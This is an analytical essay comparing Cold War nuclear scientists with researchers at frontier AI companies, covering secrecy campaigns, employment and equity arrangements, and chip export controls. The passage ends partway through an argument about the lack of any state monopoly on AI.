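# How privately employed AI researchers differ from Cold War government scientists, and which nuclear-era lessons still apply

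## The two groups of scientists and how a comparison between them can fail

From 1939 to the end of the Cold War, thousands of physicists, chemists and engineers built nuclear weapons for the United States or advised its government about them. Some also tried to influence what the government did with the weapons. Researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) today often hear that they should learn from these atomic-era scientists. That advice is good only if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter, and on the surface they differ greatly. Most leading AI researchers work for private companies, on products those companies sell.

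In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons. Physicists soon saw that this process, fission, might power a bomb. The US government paid for small experiments from late 1939 and made a major commitment in September 1942 with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) puts the cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about nine days of American war spending. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak, most of them not scientists. Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists over the whole programme, with perhaps a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Scientific work took only about 8% of the budget, but the project could not easily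 have used more money to hire more elite physicists, because there were so few of them.

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, created under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, took over from the Manhattan Project. Congress had argued at length about who should run weapons work, and chose a civilian agency, specifically not the Department of Defense, according to Davis's *GOCO History in DOE*. A committee of eminent scientists advised the new commission, and other scientists advised presidents. After the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites in 1957, President Eisenhower met scientists in the Oval Office for what the physicist Hans Bethe remembered as an "unforgettable hour", as John Rigden recounts in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (2007). Eisenhower then upgraded an existing panel into the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its eighteen members served four-year terms and met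 in Washington for two days each month, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on the advisory system. Only the chair, the president's science adviser, was a full-time aide. President Nixon disbanded the committee in 1973, as the American Institute of Physics' entry *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee* notes.

The AI researchers work mainly at frontier AI companies, private firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Their field developed through open publication. Researchers post preprints, papers put online before journal review, and anyone can read them the same day. The companies used to take a large part in this. *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay written for the newsletter Interconnects after the film *Oppenheimer* came out in 2023, compares removing Google DeepMind from the field's conferences to removing MIT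 and Stanford. By then many companies were already merging projects and restricting what their staff could share.

People usually draw three lessons from the atomic-era scientists for their successors. The first is that scientists gain influence through access, because a physicist on the president's committee can change a decision that an outside petitioner cannot. The second is that this access can lead to co-optation, in which an institution absorbs its critics and their work comes to serve the aims they had hoped to restrain. The third is that credibility, the degree to which a scientist's word gives a listener good reason to believe it, is slow to build and easy to lose.

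### Arguments about the comparison

Sophia Hatz, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, make no recommendation for AI, or would simply extend existing international law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

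She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the early years of a new technology, from the discovery of fission to the first failed attempts at international control. Others examine strategy between rival powers, or international institutions and treaties that could serve as models, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group borrows safety rules from nuclear power for use within a single country. Scientists appear as actors with their own plans mostly in the studies of the early years.

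Critics of the analogy point to many differences. Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is software, so inspectors struggle to detect and monitor it. Private firms dominate AI development, whereas the state controlled early nuclear work. AI also develops faster and less predictably, and experts disagree about its dangers, while few people disputed the dangers of the bomb after Hiroshima.

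Ord, who thinks the history is very useful, adds that AI is not a weapon and that its developers are not working on the brink of total war. According to Interconnects, the scientists building the bomb had a clear target and would know when they had succeeded, but AI research has no such end point. Interconnects also argues that the motives differ, because many Manhattan Project scientists believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers push for success even though they think it might do harm.

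Hatz replies that we can learn from a comparison even where the cases differ. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for discussing AI. For example, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal she discusses, adapts the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction to a world in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects. Nuclear history also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and one of the works Hatz reviews attributes this to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Other states might reject an AI plan that locked in one country's lead for the same reason. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because serious people once proposed giving up the bomb. Hatz considers it useful even to find out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

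All of this seems right, but it supports a looser use of history than advice to scientists requires. A strategist can borrow a concept from the Cold War and adjust it. But someone who urges a researcher to stay inside a company because the president listened to physicists inside government is making a causal claim, that staying will bring similar influence. Differences between the cases can invalidate that claim. Hatz's selection also favours supporters of the analogy, since someone who thought it useless had little reason to write the kind of work she was looking for, though she cites critics separately.

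### A test for each lesson

A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that may stop a lesson from carrying over from one to the other. Plenty of differences do no such thing. Bombs contain uranium and AI models do not, but this has no bearing on how a president chooses his advisers. To find out whether a difference matters, take a lesson through four steps:

1. State the lesson as a claim about what people did and what followed.
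2. Find the mechanism, meaning the chain of causes that led from the action to the result.
3. Find the condition that the mechanism needed in order to work.
4. Ask whether that condition holds for AI, or whether something else does the same work.

The control of nuclear materials shows why the last clause is needed. Governments slowed the spread of the bomb partly by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium. This worked because every bomb needs one or the other, and both are hard to make and possible to detect. Software doesn't meet those conditions, but training a frontier model takes many advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain, and several of the works in Hatz's review propose controlling the chips instead. Chips are an imperfect substitute because they emit no radiation, and because once a company has released a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training),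 other people can copy the model without training it again. The lesson still applies, though less strongly, and a list of differences alone would not have shown this.

A lesson can also fail before AI comes into it, if it is wrong about what caused the nuclear-era event. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped bring the letter about. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a conversation with Katja Grace, the historian Alex Wellerstein disputes the popular account, in which the letter led to the Manhattan Project and the moral is that famous scientists can move a president. The letter produced a modest committee that paid for experiments. The turning point came in 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and a British emissary persuaded Vannevar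 Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime research, to take over the work and speed it up.

The spending fits Wellerstein's account. By Ord's figures, the programme cost $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. Ord still gives Szilard the largest role in getting the government involved. Wellerstein suspects that a similar committee would have formed without Szilard, though he concedes that his interpretations are stronger than most historians'. If influence means changing a decision that would otherwise have gone differently, then Szilard's influence, the most famous example, is in doubt.

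### Szilard's campaign to withhold fission papers

In 1939 and 1940, Szilard also tried to persuade physicists not to publish their work on fission. One apparent lesson for AI is that researchers can keep dangerous knowledge from a hostile state by agreeing among themselves not to publish it.

Szilard had worried about this for years. In 1933 he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off further reactions. He patented the idea in 1934, had the British government keep the patent secret, and proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought the reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

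Fission gave Szilard a candidate for his chain reaction. Whether it would work depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and only two groups were trying to find out. Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot led the other group in Paris. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

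In early February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot about the danger of bombs and said a cable might follow. Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, he wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

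The Columbia group had meanwhile asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back the group's own papers. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan.

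Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep such a pact, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have been more persuasive. If someone else published first, the French could lose the credit and the funding for their work on nuclear power. A mistaken press report had also convinced them that the essential facts were already public in America. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

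The second attempt to withhold results went better. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion that he keep this result secret, but he withheld it after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, an easier bomb material to obtain.

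Two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, then published the first step of the process that Turner had described, without seeing its connection to fission. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences. He used his seat on one of its committees to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement. Glenn Seaborg's team at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December and also sent letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

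Weart thinks that withholding the carbon figure alone might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists measured carbon wrongly and gave it up for heavy water, which was scarce. Ord gives a reason for caution: Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. German scientists also worked out the plutonium route themselves by July 1940, about two months after Turner. The Soviet Union learned of it only in 1943, from spies.

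Grace assessed the whole campaign in a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes the study and notes that nobody had separately vetted its conclusions. According to the summary, Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor drew the military's attention to it. His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project in expectation, though the Germans fell so far behind for other reasons that this may not have mattered much. Hatz reads the study as showing limited or ambiguous success at best. Wellerstein, too, told Grace that the campaign had only modest success at keeping results quiet. In his view, its main effect was that the physicists' system of reviewing papers passed into government hands and had become military secrecy by 1943, though its founders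 had expected it to be temporary.

Secrecy required every group able to get the result to keep quiet, because one publication would undo everyone else's silence. In 1939 there were two such groups, and one refused. By the summer of 1940 physicists in Britain, France and Germany were already withholding their work because of the war, so the Americans mostly had to agree with each other. AI research has far more participants. Interconnects reports an estimate from people in closed laboratories that most of their new engineering ideas reached outsiders within 0 to 18 months. Ord, looking at Soviet spying, guesses that key ideas would leak in two months to two years even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos. The first estimate concerns ordinary diffusion and the second espionage, but both suggest that secrets are unlikely to last.

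Breit also had the advantage that nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office. AI researchers can post a preprint without any such editor's consent, but a frontier company can partly fill the editor's role by stopping its own staff from publishing. It can also withhold a model's weights without anyone else's agreement. Szilard proposed a special fund to top up the salaries of young physicists who gave up publication, and a company that pays its researchers well for unpublished work meets much the same need.

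The company cannot supply a shared view of the danger. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". AI researchers have no such common enemy and disagree about the risks. They would also find it harder to say which results to withhold. Szilard could name the numbers that mattered, but McMillan and Abelson still missed the significance of their own paper.

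So the lesson applies better to companies than to researchers as a profession, and companies that withhold results do so largely to stay ahead of competitors. If a researcher thinks a result is too dangerous to publish, the employer may well have withheld it already. Breit's example doesn't help a researcher who thinks a result is too dangerous to *use*, because the physicists' agreement covered only publication, and work on the bomb continued.

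## Who employs the researchers and what they own

A researcher who objects to how an employer uses a result can argue, refuse the work or resign. What each of these costs depends on the terms of the job. The phrase "government scientist" blurs those terms, because it runs together five roles:

- the employer, who signs the employment contract and pays the wages
- the funder, who provides the money behind those wages
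- the owner, who holds the rights to the results
- the customer, who takes delivery of the work and decides how to use it
- the person or body with the power to dismiss the researcher

Most of the atomic-era scientists who built the weapons worked for a university or a company, so the state did not fill all five roles for them.

### Contractor-run laboratories

Until 1 November 1949, the University of California employed the 1,700 people at Sandia Laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who engineered the non-nuclear parts of atomic weapons. The university ran Sandia as a branch of Los Alamos but wanted to give this work up, so the Atomic Energy Commission arranged for Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, to take over through a subsidiary. The staff kept their jobs under the new employer. The commission covered all of the subsidiary's expenses but paid it no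 fee.

Sandia was a contractor-run laboratory, where the government owned and paid for the facility while a university or company employed the staff. This was the normal arrangement. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos and at the second weapons laboratory, Livermore. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, during the war, and General Electric ran it afterwards. Monsanto and Union Carbide held contracts at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. General Electric and Westinghouse each managed a laboratory that developed reactors for submarines.

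Davis, who directed reactor development at the commission in the 1950s, thinks that requiring managers, scientists and engineers to become government employees would have slowed the work, and that the government could hardly have recruited the people it needed that way, even in wartime. He helped run this system, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Still, the commission kept the arrangement after the war, and so did its successor agencies.

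Few of the people on such a site worked directly for the government. In 1950, a year after the 1,700 had moved to the new payroll, the commission had 119 staff of its own at Sandia. By mid-1953 it had 175, 71 of them in security. In a study of atomic energy employment, Breger counted 138,519 workers across the field in 1963 and 197,466 in 1975. Private-sector firms supplied only about 30% of the jobs in the 1960s but overtook the contractor-run sites in 1973. These totals include many non-scientists and many people whose work had nothing to do with weapons.

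The government paid for the laboratories, owned what they produced and was the only customer for nuclear weapons, though it was not usually the researchers' legal employer. A contractor could dismiss a physicist, but the commission could also end that physicist's weapons career by withdrawing the security clearance needed to see classified information. Moving from the university's payroll to Western Electric's would not have helped, because both laboratories depended on the same commission.

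The government gave less direction than this may suggest. The Sandia contract left the company as much authority as possible. According to Davis, the weapons laboratories concentrated on developing new technologies and then deciding how best to use them, though the Department of Defense made its wishes known. The Army's own research laboratory, he says, mostly answered specific requests. A frontier AI company works rather like the weapons laboratories, in that it trains a general model first and finds out afterwards what people will do with it.

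### Where AI researchers work

Private companies build nearly all of the leading AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them (91.6%), academia produced one, collaborations between companies and universities produced five, and two came from other sources. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. The survey's breakdown has no separate category for government laboratories. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

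The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, for reasons such as record performance or frequent citation, so the list isn't a census. It also counts models, not people. A better guide to where researchers go is the survey of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, which Stanford HAI reports in a different chapter. These are the graduates who went into one of the three main sectors:

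| Sector | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 72 | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 154 | 362 | 442 |

In its highlights, Stanford HAI writes that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that all of the growth since 2022 has gone to academia, which reverses a decade-long trend. The chart doesn't quite support this. The *number* going to industry stayed nearly flat, while the *share* fell from 77% to 65%, a decline that the same chapter reports a few pages later. Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went to academia, eight to industry and six to government. (Industry's share in 2024 is about 63% if the total also includes graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.)

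The split of new PhDs between industry and universities did change, but "reversal" is too strong a word. Industry still took twice as many as universities did, whereas in 2010 the two were almost level. The change also rests on small numbers over just two years. The government figure is nine people, and it is the most relevant one for anyone who hopes that AI researchers will advise the state from inside.

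### Shares and vesting

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, mainly as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, even if the market price has risen. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share at no charge. Both normally vest, meaning that they become the employee's property on a schedule. Technology companies often spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first year. An employee who leaves keeps what has vested and forfeits the rest.

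The sums at Anthropic are unusually large, and they are unusually well documented because the company went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under option, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). At $83 a share, the two pools come to $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

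That average appeared in many headlines, but it is misleading. It ignores tax and the $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options. It also hides a very uneven distribution. Cameron cites estimates from the firm Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and that 600 early employees held more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites at least 400 for the last group. Outsiders have to estimate these numbers because the prospectus gives only totals.

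The average employee would lose less than $43.9 million by resigning. Anyone who left would forfeit all their restricted stock units, since none had vested by the day of the offering. At $83 a share, those units were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. The options were worth about $142 billion after exercise costs, but an employee who left would forfeit only the unvested part, and EconoTimes does not report how much had vested. The average loss would therefore be between $16 million and $43 million, and most employees would lose less than the average because early staff hold so much of the total.

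Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts the staff costs in Anthropic's ordinary running costs at about $107,000 per worker per month, or close to $1.3 million a year. This is the cost to the company, which is not the same as a salary.

A lock-up, which is separate from vesting, delays the sale of shares that people already own. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company announces its results for 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* adds that people hired as recently as 2023 could sell up to $25 million of shares on that first day. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the allowance covered former employees as well as current ones, with further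 releases over the following year. Someone who leaves can therefore still sell vested shares, but only as the lock-up releases them.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. An employee with a large holding has a personal interest in anything that affects the share price, including news about safety and regulation, so listeners may give less weight to what that employee says about either.

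Equity can also bring votes, though few in this case. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an independent trust that elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Other employees receive a special class of stock that pays nothing and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's researchers have a small formal role in governing their employer that the physicists at Los Alamos lacked.

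### Three jobs compared

The table below sets out the five roles, and the financial stake, for three people. The professor is a composite, since consulting contracts varied.

| | Staff physicist at Los Alamos, 1955 | Professor who consults for a missile firm, 1960 | Researcher at a listed AI company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | University of California | A university, with the firm as a part-time client | The company |
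| Funder | Atomic Energy Commission | The university for the salary, the Air Force (through the firm) for the fees | Investors and paying customers |
| Owner of the results | The government | The firm or the government, for the consulting work | The company |
| Customer | The government | The Air Force | Businesses, consumers and governments |
| Who can dismiss | The university, or in effect the commission | The firm can end the consulting but not the professorship | The company |
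| Financial stake | Salary | Salary and fees | Salary and equity |

The physicist and the AI researcher both have a private or university employer, but they differ in who funds and buys their work. The US government was the only funder and only customer of the physicist's work, while the AI researcher's work has many of each. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's account, and EconoTimes reports $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. A government can still be an important customer of an AI company, but the company can survive without it, which Los Alamos could not have done.

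By withdrawing a physicist's clearance, the commission could immediately bar that person from every American weapons laboratory. But an AI company can remove a researcher only from its own staff, and a competitor may well hire that person within weeks because experienced people are scarce.

The professor had more freedom than either of them. If he quarreled with the firm, he would lose his fees but still have a job that the firm didn't control. Physicists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who advised on weapons while holding posts elsewhere, had some of the same protection. Because this independence comes from having a second job, a professor who advises an AI company today has it too, unless the company pays in shares.

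### What a resignation costs

Marta, a hypothetical researcher at a listed AI company, earns a salary of $400,000. Two years ago the company granted her 48,000 restricted stock units and 20,000 options, which vest in 16 equal quarterly instalments over four years. The share price is $83 and her exercise price is $2.91. Both prices come from Anthropic, and the other details are invented.

After two years, half of each grant has vested. If Marta resigns today, she forfeits 24,000 units and 10,000 options:

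24,000 × $83 + 10,000 × ($83 − $2.91) = $2,792,900

She keeps the other half, which is worth the same amount before tax. Waiting one more quarter would save about $349,000 of the half she would lose, while her salary for those three months is $100,000. The same is true the next quarter, so an employee who has decided to leave on principle can always find a financial reason to leave a little later. Companies commonly make new grants before the old ones run out, so the amount at stake may never reach zero.

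The cost of resigning also depends on the share price. At Anthropic's closing prices on its first two days of trading, Marta would have forfeited $3.27 million by resigning on the Thursday and $2.97 million by resigning on the Friday.

A staff physicist who left Los Alamos in 1955 gave up a salary and probably a house, since the government owned the town. This was a serious loss for a family, but those who stayed could not expect a payout worth several times their salary.

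Equity makes leaving more expensive, but it also makes leaving easier to afford. Marta could live for years on her vested half without working, which no salaried physicist could have counted on. For a recent hire with a large grant that is still almost all unvested, the expense of leaving outweighs the security. The reverse may be true for someone who joined early and has been vesting for several years, so the people who know the most about a company could be the ones most able to leave.

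Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the incentive. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, which Fore reports could come to over $100 billion. Someone who plans to donate unvested shares to a good cause still has a reason to stay until the shares vest, and may find that reason more respectable than wanting the money for themselves.

### Moving into government

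If Marta resigns to work on AI policy for the US government, she forfeits the same $2.79 million. On the main federal pay scale, which stops a little short of $200,000, she also earns at most about half her previous salary, though some agencies can pay more. Over the two years in which the rest of her grant would have vested, the move costs her around $3.2 million before tax, if the share price doesn't change.

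The shares she has kept then become a legal problem. Federal criminal law forbids executive-branch officials from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Officials may ignore up to $15,000 of listed shares in the companies a matter affects, but Marta has about $2 million from her stock units alone. She has to sell her shares, stay out of those matters or get a waiver.

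How much this restricts her depends on her job. A licensing decision about her old employer counts as a particular matter, and a rule aimed at a handful of frontier AI companies may too, but a broad policy affecting the whole economy normally doesn't. If her job is to regulate frontier AI companies, staying out of everything that affects one of them would rule out most of her work.

Officials usually resolve a conflict of interest by selling their stock. An official who must sell can ask for a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax, as long as the money goes into something neutral such as Treasury bonds or a diversified fund. But Marta may not be able to sell. If she worked under a lock-up like Anthropic's, less than half of her stock would be free for sale even after the annual results. She might then have to sit out decisions for months, however willing she was to give up every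 share. Her old company also could not let her shares keep vesting as a reward for public service, because another federal law bars outsiders from paying officials for their government work.

A physicist who moved from Los Alamos to the commission's staff faced none of this. He changed employers, possibly for less money, but he had no shares to sell because nobody owned shares in Los Alamos.

Equity does not fully explain the shortage of AI researchers in government, however. The new PhDs in the Stanford HAI survey had no unvested shares to lose, yet only nine of them took government jobs in 2024. Expected pay must account for some of that, and eligibility for more. Nonresident students earned 55% of the American doctorates in AI software fields that year, while most federal jobs require citizenship. Changing the rules on shareholdings would help bring in experienced people like Marta but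 would not make foreign graduates eligible.

The typical bomb designer was employed by a university or a company, so the usual contrast between state-employed nuclear scientists and privately employed AI researchers is mostly not real. The financial arrangements do differ. One government paid for the nuclear work, owned it and took delivery of it, so a scientist who wanted to change how it was used had to persuade that government. An AI researcher has to persuade a company that answers to investors and customers, and the researcher often owns part of that company. Any lesson that depends on a scientist having little to lose except a salary needs checking before anyone applies it to AI researchers.

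## What it means that no state has a monopoly on AI

If an AI researcher persuades their employer to change what it does, its competitors can still carry on as before. People usually describe this difference from the nuclear era by saying that no state has a monopoly on AI.

A state monopoly is a government's exclusive legal control over a technology within its own territory. The US government has had one over nuclear weapons since 1946. Until 1949 it was also the only government with the bomb, which is easy to confuse with having a monopoly at home.

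### What the US government owned

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed after scientists campaigned for civilian control, gave the government control over the "production, ownership, and use" of fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The Atomic Energy Commission became the owner of all such material in the country and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Others could own only small research facilities. Section 11 barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and it revoked existing ones in return for compensation. Other sections made information about weapons secret.

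The president had the final say over the weapons and could direct the commission to deliver them to the armed forces. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that people often cite the act as the legal basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although its text does not address their use.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* provided for a private nuclear industry, which the 1946 act had not done. Companies could own reactors under a government licence and patent inventions that weren't solely for weapons. They still couldn't own the fuel, because the new act kept all "special nuclear material" (the act's term for fissionable material) in government ownership, so electricity companies had to lease it. Congress ended that rule in 1964, but the same law left the government's power to regulate the material intact, according to statutory notes reprinted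 by CustomsMobile, a site that carries the US Code. Private ownership of nuclear weapons remained illegal.

The 1964 change matters for AI because it separated ownership from control. A utility could own its uranium but still needed federal permission to do almost anything with it. A law that licensed private AI companies would be much more like this arrangement than like the state ownership of 1946, where comparisons with AI usually start.

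### The end of sole possession

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. According to the reference article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the act cut the British government off from American information, even though British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and this helped push Britain into building its own weapons. The US government's strict domestic monopoly therefore made it slightly harder for the United States to remain the only country with the bomb.

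In January 1950 President Truman decided that the United States would pursue the hydrogen bomb. His decision bound every American weapons laboratory but not the Soviet programme, which was already working on the same problem. Even when state control was strictest, a scientist who persuaded the president could settle only what the United States would do.

### Several companies in two countries

No government has exclusive control of frontier AI, even within its own borders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete in the United States, and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete in China. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

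Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the competition. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far they trail the best closed models. For each open-weight model, he took its score on an index of benchmark results and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

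The lag grows by a day for every day without a new open release, so the figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages over a longer period are slightly higher than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is less favourable to open models than Raschka's. All these measures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the closed laboratories' real lead is probably longer.

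Mozilla also reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have stopped American companies from releasing weights, but nobody can recall the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

### Chips in the place of fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and the United States restricts their export to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how far one of the largest Chinese sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, lags behind. They identified the site's cooling equipment in satellite images and inferred from how much heat it could remove that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to AI hardware. Three of the buildings were already running.

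They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that Horinger held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has roughly three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 each have 2.5 times that of an H100. Horinger therefore had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, had about 14 times as much.

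That puts Horinger at roughly 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% range for Horinger is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or between 3% and 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. This compares two sites rather than two countries, and two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The national picture is similar, though. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and name export controls as the main constraint on its growth.

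A three-month gap between models is surprisingly small given such a large gap in hardware. Part of the explanation is that a developer with 7% of a rival's computing power can still train a model, though it will be weaker or arrive later, whereas a country with 7% of the plutonium it needs for a bomb can't build one.

*AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists other sources that Chinese developers use: smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own. Renting alone is a big loophole, and it has no equivalent for plutonium, which a country could not use remotely. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026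 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and not far short of that of Colossus 2.

That forecast dates from October. In November, according to Parekh, the US government and American AI companies moved to block all three sources at once. He expects the American lead of three to six months to grow to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Exports of chips are easier to stop than the spread of ideas. If Parekh and Ahmed are right, controls on chips and access to models can limit rivals to some extent, as controls on fissile material did, but the delay is only a matter of months.

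Export controls also differ from the 1946 act in whom they restrict. The act took fissile material away from Americans, while export controls keep chips from foreigners and let American companies buy as many as they can afford. Export controls can therefore protect a national lead, but they don't give the government any say over what an American company trains.

### The argument from no monopoly

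The case against relying on access to a single decision-maker can be set out in four steps:

1. If one body has exclusive control of a technology, its decision settles what happens to that technology wherever its control extends.
2. No body has exclusive control of frontier AI, in the United States or in the world.
3. If one developer holds back, others will do the same thing soon enough that its restraint makes little difference.
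4. Therefore, persuading one decision-maker is not enough.

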